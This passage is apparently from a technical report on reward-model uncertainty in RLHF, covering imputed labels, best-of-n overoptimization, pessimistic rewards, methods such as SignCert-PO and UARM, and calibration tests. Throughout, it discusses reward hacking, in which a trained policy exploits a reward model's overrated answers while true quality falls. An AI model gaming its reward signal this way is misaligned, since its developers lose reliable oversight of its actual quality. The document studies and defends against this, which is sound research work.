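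Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two "anchor" labels for each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of opinions put an answer above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its quality has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first figure is 69% instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

The preference labels came from datasets in which several annotators voted on each pair, and the share of votes served as a soft label. Either a Skywork reward model or DeepSeek judges imputed the anchor labels. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama trained on the dataset MultiPref, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on RewardBench to 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary reward model and 73.2% for a variance model without anchors. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored model scored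 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from the extra supervision by stronger models.

The standard deviation s measures aleatoric uncertainty, while the posterior's standard deviation measures epistemic uncertainty. In the running example, a million human labels would shrink the posterior's standard deviation to about 0.002 but leave s unchanged. Missing labels leave the developers uncertain about s as well as about r, and a single output value for s doesn't show that uncertainty.

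The distinction affects which answers a cautious rule avoids. In best-of-n tests, Fang and colleagues ranked answers by a low quantile of each answer's reward distribution, which penalizes a large s, and this raised the score from a separate gold model. Such a rule avoids answers people disagree about, but it can still pick a kind of answer that no person has ever compared, if the imputed labels for it all agree and the model has learned a small s from them.

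## Passing the uncertainty on to the policy

Even a reward model with an accurate standard error can mislead a policy if training uses only the average reward. Training and best-of-n selection both favor answers with high rewards. A reward can be high because the answer is good or because the reward model overrates it, so a more intensive search finds more overrated answers.

### Why selection magnifies errors

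Suppose the policy writes 100 equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error. Best-of-n selection then keeps the answer with the largest error. On average, the largest of 100 such errors is 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the reward model overrates the selected answer by that much, even though its errors average out over all 100 answers.

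Developers who know the size of the reward model's errors can allow for how much the winning answer is overrated. If they count 9,000 imputed labels as human, their estimate of the error variance is ten times too small, so their standard deviation is about 3.2 times too small. They expect the winner to be overrated by only 0.8 of a true standard deviation when the actual figure is 2.5, and they mistake the other 1.7 for quality. With 10,000 answers, they expect 1.2 when the actual figure is 3.9.

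When answers do differ in quality, part of a high reward is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for this part. If quality X and error Z are independent and normal with mean zero, an answer with reward x has an expected quality of

x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error each have a variance of 1, the best of 100 answers has an expected reward of 3.55, but its expected quality is only 1.77. Developers who think the error variance is 0.1 would attribute the remaining 1.9 of the total variance to quality and expect a quality of 3.37.

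Under these assumptions, more selection never lowers quality, but quality rises less than the rewards do. In practice, quality can fall, so some errors must be larger or more systematic than those assumed in the formula.

### How overoptimization looked in 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this decline with a design that later work copied. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policies' outputs with the gold model. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

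They expressed the amount of optimization as d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n selection, the gold reward followed

d(a − b·d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

d(a − b·log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels both raised the gold scores.

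In one of their checks that bears directly on imputed labels, training a proxy four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training it once on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off in their experiments. It stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

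How far the policy should move therefore depends on how much the labels reveal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves a limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model in which every answer's quality is an independent normal draw:

gain ≤ s√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here, s is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the limit. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward.

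In this model, labels derived from 1,000 human comparisons add no information about quality, so M remains 1,000. Setting M to 10,000 would make the divergence limit too high by about log 10, or 2.3. Real reward models generalize between similar answers, so the formula is more useful for seeing how the limit scales than for choosing an exact K.

### Deriving a pessimistic reward

A KL penalty penalizes every departure from the reference model, even towards answers that people have compared many times. Pessimism instead lowers an answer's reward according to how uncertain that reward is.

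Hahami and colleagues derive the size of the reduction by imagining an opponent. The reward model gives a distribution p for an answer's reward r. The opponent can replace p with any distribution Q to make the average reward low, but pays a cost for moving away from p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

minimum over Q of [ average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ].

1. The opponent's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward value by e^(−r/β) and rescales. Let M₀ be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, which is the rescaling factor.
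2. The log-ratio between Q and p is then −r/β − log M₀. Averaging it under Q and multiplying by β gives the opponent's cost, −(average of r under Q) − β log M₀.
3. Adding the average reward cancels the first term and leaves

   pessimistic reward = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) under p ).

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average in the last line is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the pessimistic reward becomes

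μ − σ²/(2β).

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, so there is no extra setting to tune. They note that the two values could differ, since β limits the opponent rather than the policy.

The three rules that Coste and colleagues tried on ensembles follow from this formula. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing anything, and the result is the plain mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the result is the lowest reward in the ensemble. When the rewards are normally distributed, the result is the variance penalty, with λ = 1/(2β).

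For example, suppose four members of an ensemble give an answer a reward of 3 and the fifth gives it 0. The mean is 2.4 and the sample variance is 1.8.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −6.60 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty lowers the reward far below any ensemble member's reward. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a few members are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution in more detail. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of √(2/(J − 1)) for J members, which is about 71% for five members and would be 32% with 20 label sets.

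The derivation assumes caution by including an opponent, so it doesn't prove that developers should be cautious. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without an opponent, which treats e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averages over the uncertain reward. This version gives μ + σ²/(2β), a bonus for uncertainty. The minus sign is preferable because policy training selects for overrated answers.

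### When false certainty changes the winner

Suppose β = 0.5, so that the penalty equals the variance, and rewards are measured relative to the same reference answer, so that arbitrary constants cancel. Answer A has a mean reward of 2.0 and a variance of 1.0, and answer B has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 0.2.

| Variances used | Score of A | Score of B | Change in the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
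| None (no penalty) | 2.00 | 1.60 | × 2.2 |
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.40 | × 0.45 |
| Ten times too small | 1.90 | 1.58 | × 1.9 |

With the correct variances, B scores higher, and training makes A less likely relative to B. If the variances are ten times too small, A scores higher, and the policy changes almost as much as it would with no penalty.

If every variance is too small by the same factor, developers can restore the correct scores exactly by multiplying the penalty weight λ by that factor. Hahami and colleagues suggest that when developers tune λ freely, it may already compensate for such errors.

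No such adjustment works if imputed labels shrink some variances more than others. Suppose most labels for answers like A are imputed, which makes A's variance appear to be 0.1. People supplied all the labels for answers like B, and its variance is correctly estimated at 0.2. After the penalty, A now scores 1.9 and B scores 1.4. A stronger penalty widens the gap, because B looks more uncertain even though the evidence for it is better.

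The penalty makes little difference to the worked-example preference. The 1,000 human labels give its margin a variance of 0.005, so with β = 0.5 the penalty lowers the margin only from 0.85 to 0.84. The danger is in topics that people never labelled. The topic with 90 imputed pairs and no human ones should have a variance of 1 and a penalty of 1.0, but the penalty is only 0.04 if the imputed pairs count as human.

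### Down-weighting answers that could go either way

Recent methods often change how much each answer contributes to training instead of lowering its reward. Many modify GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average (standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

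Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before an answer's advantage A changed sign. The smallest such change is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h is the answer's internal description and h̄ is the group average. An answer with a small advantage and an unusual description has a small Δ. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. It sets ε so that a chosen share of the answers in each batch has Δ below ε, and for those answers it reverses the direction of the update.

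The tests of the method used gold reward models in place of people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's output to the reference text. Plain training used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. AdvPO lowers rewards using uncertainty in the final layer, and BSPO keeps the policy close to the kinds of answers in the original data.

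| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 37.8 |
| Plain training | 21.0 | 66.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble penalty | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 36.0 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 31.3 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO gave the best result in two of these three settings. The ensemble penalty left the Pythia policy worse than it had been before training, and replacing its three small reward models with full-sized ones didn't help (5.9%). On summaries with Qwen, AdvPO, the ensemble penalty and SignCert-PO all scored below plain training, though SignCert-PO's gap was within the variation between runs.

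Much of the gain on Pythia came from avoiding a late collapse. Plain training reached 55.8% at its best point before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. Developers could recover most of the difference by stopping plain training at its best point, but they would need fresh human judgments to identify that point. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because its gold reward also collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Its advantage was largest when the reward model had been trained on the fewest comparisons.

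SignCert-PO ignores the number of labels, so imputed labels can't create false certainty by being counted as human labels. If imputed labels inflate every reward by the same factor, Δ and ε grow together and the weights stay the same. But the method allows for changes of equal size in every direction of the final layer, so it treats a feature that people compared 1,000 times the same as one they never compared.

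### Weighting answers by the width of an interval

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, show how a single bad score can distort a GRPO group. In their example, one of four answers to a request for a brief tip is concise and useful and gets a reward of 8.0, while another is long and full of buzzwords and gets 20.0. The outlier raises the group average to 9.0, so the useful answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the long one has +1.66.

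Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict quantiles of each answer's rating, then uses held-out ratings to adjust the width of its intervals. It converts the width into a noise variance σᵢ² and multiplies the answer's advantage by

S / (S + σᵢ²),

where S is the variance of rewards within the group after subtracting the average noise. An answer whose noise variance is four times S gets a weight of 0.2. If the noise variance were ten times too small, the weight would be at least 0.71.

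The reported experiments test the intervals, not the policy. Pan and colleagues selected the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in those answers' ratings the reward model explained. It explained 54.3% on HelpSteer (52.7% for the best other method), 79.4% on UltraFeedback (77.0%) and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF (95.5%). Pan and colleagues leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

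GPT-4 supplied the held-out ratings in UltraFeedback, so an interval with correct coverage on them describes the rating GPT-4 would give. The interval can be narrow even when people would rate the answer quite differently.

### Thresholds and discounts

A simpler approach is to penalize or discard answers whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for qualities such as helpfulness. Without an uncertainty penalty, a policy trained with PPO beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Penalizing uncertain answers raised the win rate at all three thresholds they tried (10, 30 and 50). The most lenient threshold worked best because, they explain, the stricter ones left too few useful answers to learn from.

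They also tested repeated rounds of direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on pairs of its own answers that the reward model has ranked. Using every pair made the policy much worse. When they kept only the less uncertain half, the policy did better than one trained with a reward model built to match the starting policy. A single model's variance mainly predicts how much ratings vary, so these results don't show that the method detects a lack of human labels.

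Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by

1 + λ(0.5σ_m + 0.5σ_h),

where σ_m is the disagreement within an ensemble and σ_h is the disagreement between annotators. The tests used simulated robots and grid worlds, not language models. On a 10 × 10 grid with "trap" squares that looked rewarding but were bad, discounting cut visits to the traps from 4,290 to 274, a 93.6% reduction. The observed reward fell from 166 to 1.2, as it should if most of that reward came from traps.

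An ablation on trap visits shows that the uncertainty has to affect the policy's decisions. Ordinary learning averaged 16.2 visits, and measuring annotator and ensemble disagreement without using them to discount rewards only lowered the average to 13.5. Discounting by annotator disagreement alone lowered it to 9, by ensemble disagreement alone to 4, and by both to close to 0.

The test favoured the method because Singha programmed one of the three simulated annotators to rate traps erratically. Avoiding traps also wasn't enough to make the agent's average true return positive. In the main grid test it was −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary learning. Dividing uncertain rewards is also unsafe for language reward models, whose rewards can be negative. A reward of −2 divided by 2 becomes −1, which makes the uncertain answer look better.

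### Where pessimism goes wrong

A penalty can suppress a good answer just because it is unfamiliar. In the example with A and B, the correct pessimistic scores favour B. But if the two distributions are right and independent, A has a 64% chance of being the better answer and also has the higher expected reward. Choosing B makes sense only if the developers distrust the distributions or care more about avoiding bad answers than about finding good ones.

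The loss can also persist, because a policy that avoids unfamiliar answers produces few of them, so people rarely compare them and the uncertainty stays high. When developers choose which answers to label, the bonus for uncertainty may therefore be more useful than the penalty.

A uniform penalty doesn't affect the choice between answers, because it cancels in the margins. Similarly, when all the answers in a group are equally noisy, UARM gives them the same weight, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between the answers. Ono and colleagues prove a related result for a single worst-case change to the final layer that applies to all answers at once. This change adds one shared correction to the policy's update and doesn't separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. In Singha's grid, an existing method with broad pessimism had slightly more trap visits than ordinary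 learning.

Pessimism also does not correct errors that the uncertainty estimate misses. In the worked example, rounded labels give a margin of 3.48, and curvature from the human pairs gives it a variance of 0.03. With β = 0.5, the penalty lowers the margin to 3.45, while the correct value is 0.85. The uncertainty estimate also misses a judge's consistent bias, just as it missed the bias toward lists that every ensemble member shared in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

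### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge or to people

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide when to get more information. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a fast model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference to predict the margin between two answers. When the model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they had DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model, compare the answers instead.

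The uncertainty score is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ),

where φ describes the pair and Σ is the inverse of a curvature matrix like the H of the Laplace approximation. It measures how far a pair lies from the training data, which is epistemic uncertainty. Xu and colleagues deliberately don't route pairs just because the predicted probability is close to 50%, since a stronger judge can't settle a question on which people disagree.

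| Share of RewardBench pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending 9.2% of the pairs to the judge achieved more than a third of the gain from sending all of them. The evaluation took 245 seconds, compared with 107 without the judge and 1,113 with every pair sent to it.

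The effect on a trained policy was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the fast model alone and 29.8% when the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs went to the judge. Sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5%. Sending fewer random pairs gave 26.5% and 27.7%, both lower than the fast model alone, so a difference of one or two points could partly be noise.

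Routing can reintroduce both errors from single imputation. Xu and colleagues turn each verdict into a probability close to 0 or 1, or exactly 50% for a tie, so a preference that splits people 70–30 can enter policy training as a near-certainty. Imputed pairs in the fast model's training data would also enlarge the curvature matrix and reduce u, so the pairs that people never labelled might not reach the judge.

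Xu and colleagues also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators. The new labels reduce the uncertainty, whereas pessimism only compensates for it. In the topic with no human labels, ten human labels that split about evenly would cut the variance from 1 to 0.29, and with β = 0.5 the penalty would fall by the same amount. The policy would then be penalized much less for using good answers on that topic.

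Developers shouldn't send annotators only the pairs the reward model is uncertain about, because annotators would then never see its confident mistakes, including those it learned from a biased judge. Developers can also send a small random share of the confident pairs.

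## Checking whether the stated confidence is right

Developers can also test the reward model with the human labels they collect on a random share of pairs, if they keep some of those labels out of training. A team would start with the labels it already has and finish with the most expensive test, which is asking people to judge the trained policy's answers.

### Hiding labels that people gave

The first test treats some human labels as missing and checks how well the imputer fills them in.

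1. The developers set aside 200 of the 1,000 human labels at random, keeping comparisons that share a prompt or an annotator together.
2. They refit the imputer on the other 800 and impute the 200 exactly as they would impute pairs that nobody labelled.
3. They compare the imputer's probabilities with the hidden labels.
4. They repeat this with a different 200 until the test has covered all 1,000.

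No part of the procedure may use a hidden label. For example, the prompts for the judges behind Skywork-Reward-V2 included similar human-labelled pairs, so a team using such a judge needs to remove the hidden pairs from its pool of examples.

Scoring an imputer by how often its label matches the hidden one favours the wrong imputer. In the running example, always naming the first answer matches a hidden label 70% of the time, while drawing each label with the correct probability matches only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). In *Masking criteria for selecting an imputation model*, Yang, Suen and Chen (2025) prove more generally that the imputer with the lowest expected error on hidden values always fills in one best value instead of drawing at random. One of their remedies is to score the probability that the imputer gave to each hidden value. For preference labels this is the usual log loss,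 which favours the correct 70% over the rounded 97%.

Developers should compute the score separately for each imputer, each kind of prompt and each range of margins, because errors can cancel in an average. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from weather forecasting. A model forecasts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The overall frequency is 30%, but the forecast is wrong for both kinds. An imputer's errors on coding and writing prompts can cancel in the same way.

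Hidden labels also come only from pairs that people chose to label. Hossain and Milani removed values from five complete datasets in different ways, and both accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the missingness became less random. On one dataset, the imputation method MICE had an average error of 0.33 standard deviations when values were missing by chance and 0.52 when large or small values were more likely to be missing. So if annotators skip close calls, hiding labels at random will make the imputer look better than it is. Murray describes diagnostics that adjust for each item's estimated chance of being observed, but these can't correct for skipping that depends on the preference itself.

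A related check can reveal features that the imputer ignores. The developers use the imputer to redraw the labels of human-labelled pairs many times, then compare a summary of each redrawn set with the same summary of the human labels. Cai, van Buuren and Vink (2022), in *Graphical and numerical diagnostic tools to assess multiple imputation models*, expect the real data to lie near the centre of such replicates when the imputation model suits the analysis. For example, if 1,000 pairs differ only in a citation and people preferred the cited answer in 900 of them, the cited answer would be preferred in only about 470 to 530 pairs in each replicate from the imputer that reads answers without their citations.

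### Why imputed labels can't be the test

Suppose the developers hold out a tenth of all 10,000 labels after rounding. About 97% of the held-out labels favour the first answer, and the reward model predicts 97%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But its prediction is off by 27 percentage points when compared with human labels alone. Agreement with held-out imputed labels shows that the reward model has learned to predict the imputer's labels, and the agreement would be just as close if the imputer were wrong about people's preferences.

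Tests of stated confidence often use model-generated labels because human data are scarce. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language-model judges to state the share of people who would prefer an answer. Most datasets have too few annotators per pair to estimate that share, so the paper uses about 110,000 labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash for training and evaluation.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse calibration when the test labels contain errors. A larger test set generally doesn't remove the bias these errors cause, and a majority vote may not either. Adjusting a model to match unreliable labels can make its confidence less accurate. For example, if developers recalibrated a reward model that correctly predicts 70% to a judge that picks the first answer 80% of the time, the model's prediction would move to 80%.

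Their correction needs two rates, b, how often the judge picks the first answer when a person does, and a, how often it does so when the person picks the second. It replaces each judge label A (1 for the first answer, 0 for the second) with

(A − a) / (b − a).

In the earlier table of 1,000 shared pairs, b is 680/700, or 0.97, and a is 120/300, or 0.40. The correction turns the judge's share of 80% into (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.97 − 0.40), or 70%, which matches the human share. It assumes that a and b don't vary with the reward model's prediction, and a judge that errs more on close calls would violate that assumption. Hanada and Futami's method can also estimate the rates without true labels, but only if the annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Language-model judges share too many errors for that, so the developers still need human labels.

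### Expected calibration error

Once the developers have hidden human labels, they can summarize the reward model's calibration in one number. They sort the predictions into bins and compute

expected calibration error = Σ (share of labels in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

The following table shows invented data for 500 hidden labels. "Prediction" is the probability the model assigns to the answer it favours, and "observed" is how often people chose that answer.

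| Bin | Labels | Average prediction | Observed | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 53% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 61% | 4 | 0.8 |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 68% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 80–90% | 100 | 85% | 74% | 11 | 2.2 |
| 90–100% | 100 | 96% | 80% | 16 | 3.2 |

The contributions add up to 8.0 percentage points. The predictions are too high in every bin, and the gap grows with confidence, as expected after rounding or applying a confidence threshold.

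Preference datasets often list the winner first. If the developers measured how often the first-listed answer wins in such a dataset, they would get 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting each comparison in both orders. Measuring how often the favoured answer wins, as in the table, also avoids it.

Accuracy is only a rough guide to calibration. Thies and colleagues measured both for reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. More accurate models were usually better calibrated, but the link was weaker for mathematics and following precise instructions than for safety.

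A uniform error is easy to repair. *WildReward* (2026) fitted two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a × margin + b) matched the outcomes on half of a benchmark, and the calibration error on the other half was below 3%. In the running example, a = 0.24 would bring the rounded margin of 3.48 back to 0.85. But the same a would also shrink the correct margin for a citation from 2.20 to 0.54, lowering the stated preference from 90% to 63%.

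### How many labels the test needs

With 100 labels in a bin and a true preference near 50%, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show gaps. With the five bins above, chance alone would produce an expected calibration error of about 3 points. An error of 8.0 points therefore indicates real miscalibration, but 3.5 might be due to chance. Developers can find this baseline for their own data by drawing labels from the model's probabilities many times and computing the error each time.

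Splitting the data by kind of prompt increases the noise. If the 500 labels cover five kinds of prompt, each bin has about 20 labels per kind, and the standard deviation near 50% is 11 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take 2,500 labels in every bin.

The choice of bins also affects the measured calibration error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the binned error can be too high or too low, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Wide bins hide errors that cancel out. If half the predictions in a bin are 72% with a true rate of 78%, and the other half are 78% with a true rate of 72%, the gap between the bin's average prediction and its true rate is zero, even though each prediction is off by 6 points.

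No method avoids the problem completely. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain that without assumptions about how smoothly the errors vary, no estimator of calibration error is reliable for every possible dataset, however large. They propose a measure without bins, which sorts the predictions, multiplies each prediction's miss (label minus probability) by its neighbour's, and averages the products. The average is zero for a calibrated model and about 0.01 if neighbouring predictions are both 10 points too high, since it reflects the square of the error. One of their tests has a guaranteed false-alarm rate at any sample size, but it is cautious. With 1,000 labels, predictions near 50% and a 5% false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm only when the average exceeds 0.033, which corresponds to a uniform error of 18 points.

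### Good calibration with the wrong standard error

A reward model can pass all of these tests and still greatly understate its uncertainty. Adding 9,000 soft labels keeps the calibration error at zero but lowers the reported standard error of the margin from 0.069 to 0.022, which is too low. Calibration compares predicted and observed frequencies, and doesn't measure how much the prediction would change with a different set of human labels.

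The most direct way to check the standard error is to collect a fresh sample of 1,000 human labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the imputation. Two independent margins should typically differ by √2 × 0.069, or about 0.10, whereas a reported standard error of 0.022 implies a difference of only about 0.03.

Developers who can't afford new labels can split the 1,000 they have into ten groups of 100 and run the procedure on each. They need to refit the imputer for each group, because reusing the same 9,000 imputed labels would make the ten margins nearly identical. The margins should have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and dividing by √10 recovers 0.069. This estimate is uncertain by about a quarter, and a large network may behave differently with a tenth of the labels.

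Repeated annotations can also show whether comparisons with the same prediction really are alike. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a group of X-rays a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly show such a bone and half clearly not. One label per scan gives a 50–50 split in both cases. With two independent labels per scan, doctors would disagree half the time in the first case and never in the second.

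In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a calibration error for models that output a mean m and an epistemic variance σ². The error is the sum of two gaps, one between m and the average label and one between m² + σ² and the average squared preference probability. Two labels per item are enough to estimate the second gap, because the chance that two independent annotators both pick the first answer is the square of the preference probability.

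When two annotators label pairs with a predicted preference of 70% for the first answer, both pick that answer 49% of the time if the true preference is 70% on every pair. If the true preference is 90% on half of the pairs and 50% on the rest, both pick it 53% of the time. The difference of 0.04 is the epistemic variance in the second case, so a stated standard deviation of 0.2 would be right there and much too large in the first case. With 100 pairs labelled by two annotators, chance moves the estimated variance by about 0.02, and with 1,000 by less than 0.01.

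However, repeated annotation doesn't check the 0.069. If the model predicts 70% for every pair and the true figure is 72%, the variance between pairs is zero even though every prediction is two points too low. Only new human samples show how far off such a shared estimate could be.

### What RewardUQ tested

The broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models is *RewardUQ*, which tested four methods:

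- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters;
- dropout, which trains a policy directly on preferences, derives rewards from the change in its log-probabilities, and measures how they vary when random parts of the last internal layer are switched off 20 times;
- a Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation.

Each method gives a reward r and an uncertainty u, which form the interval r ± βu. The intervals of two answers give an upper and a lower bound on the probability that one beats the other. To test these bounds, *RewardUQ* sorts them into bins and counts only violations:

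bound error = Σ (share of labels in the bin) × max(observed frequency − average upper bound, 0).

If the average upper bound in a bin is 75% and people choose the answer 78% of the time, the bin has an error of 3 percentage points. If they choose it 70% of the time, the error is zero. The error for lower bounds is the same because every comparison is counted in both orders.

A model with extremely wide intervals would have no bound error, so *RewardUQ* also uses a ranking score that rewards useful confidence. A prediction is confident if the two answers' reward intervals don't overlap. With T correct and F wrong predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

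CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT), with α = 0.2.

Suppose 80 of 100 predictions are correct, and 50 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones are confident. The score is 50/84 − 5/36, or 0.46. If narrower intervals make 70 of the correct predictions and 12 of the wrong ones confident, the score rises to 0.50, even though the share of wrong predictions that are confident has risen from 25% to 60%. A higher score therefore doesn't imply that the intervals represent the uncertainty more accurately.

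The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, though the adapters and dropout were tested only up to 4 billion. Some started from the general-purpose Qwen 3, and others from Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already been trained as a reward model. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork set (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (273,000), and all the final tests used RewardBench.

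No method was best everywhere, and starting from a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did worse than adapters and dropout when the starting model was plain Qwen 3.

Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models. The indirect evidence for this is that the share of confident mistakes fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. However, in the calibration plots for 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller models, not the larger ones, were slightly overconfident when they were certain. Calibration error was typically below 10 points and bound error below 4, but bound error rose sharply for the 32-billion-parameter ensemble of heads.

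GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and models supplied most of the labels used to train the Skywork starting models. *RewardUQ* doesn't state who labelled its other two training sets. It computes its intervals as if every training label were observed, so they don't account for the possibility that people would have chosen differently from GPT-4. *RewardUQ* also left out policy training to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the effects of reinforcement learning, so it can't show which method would protect a policy.

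The bound error would not reveal the counting error either. In the running example, adding two of the false standard errors to the margin gives an upper bound of 70.9%. If the true preference were 72%, the bound error would be 1.1 points, which is less than the 1.4 points by which chance typically moves a share measured on 1,000 test labels.

### Adding imputed labels in steps

Developers can test for the counting error by changing only the number of imputed labels. They keep the human training labels fixed, add imputed labels in steps, and retrain each time with the same settings. At every step they plot the stated uncertainty next to the error on a separate set of human labels. The expected results for the running example are as follows.

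| Imputed labels added | Stated standard error, soft labels | Loss on human labels, soft | Stated standard error, rounded labels | Loss on human labels, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.61 | 0.069 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.61 | 0.063 | 0.68 |
| 3,000 | 0.035 | 0.61 | 0.060 | 0.83 |
| 9,000 | 0.022 | 0.61 | 0.059 | 1.07 |

With soft labels, the stated uncertainty falls by two-thirds but the error stays the same, so the model is treating imputed labels as evidence. With rounded labels, the error rises while the stated uncertainty falls slightly.

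A flat error line needs a control, because real labels might not have lowered the error visibly either. In the running example, 9,000 more human labels would cut the average loss by only about 0.0005. The test works better on many narrow topics with few human labels each. With ten labels per topic, the error in the fitted preferences adds roughly 0.05 to the loss, and 90 more human labels per topic would remove most of that. Developers with a fully human-labelled dataset can hide most of its labels, then plot the error and the stated uncertainty as they restore the real labels in steps, and again as they add imputed labels instead. If the stated uncertainty falls equally fast in both cases but the error falls only with real labels, the confidence gained from imputed labels is false.

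If an outside judge provides real information, the error should also fall as its labels are added. The stated uncertainty is believable only to the extent that the error falls with it.

### Answers from the trained policy

All the tests so far use pairs like those in the training data. Policy training moves the answers away from that data, so a reward model that passes every test can still be overoptimized.

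Developers can take a random sample of prompts, generate one answer from the trained policy and one from the starting model for each, and ask people which they prefer without telling them which model wrote which. If the reward model predicts that the trained policy's answers win 90% of the time but people choose them only 60% of the time, the rewards no longer track human preferences. With 400 comparisons, the human figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance would not explain a 30-point gap. A language-model judge is a poor substitute for people because it may share the reward model's preference that the policy has learned to exploit.

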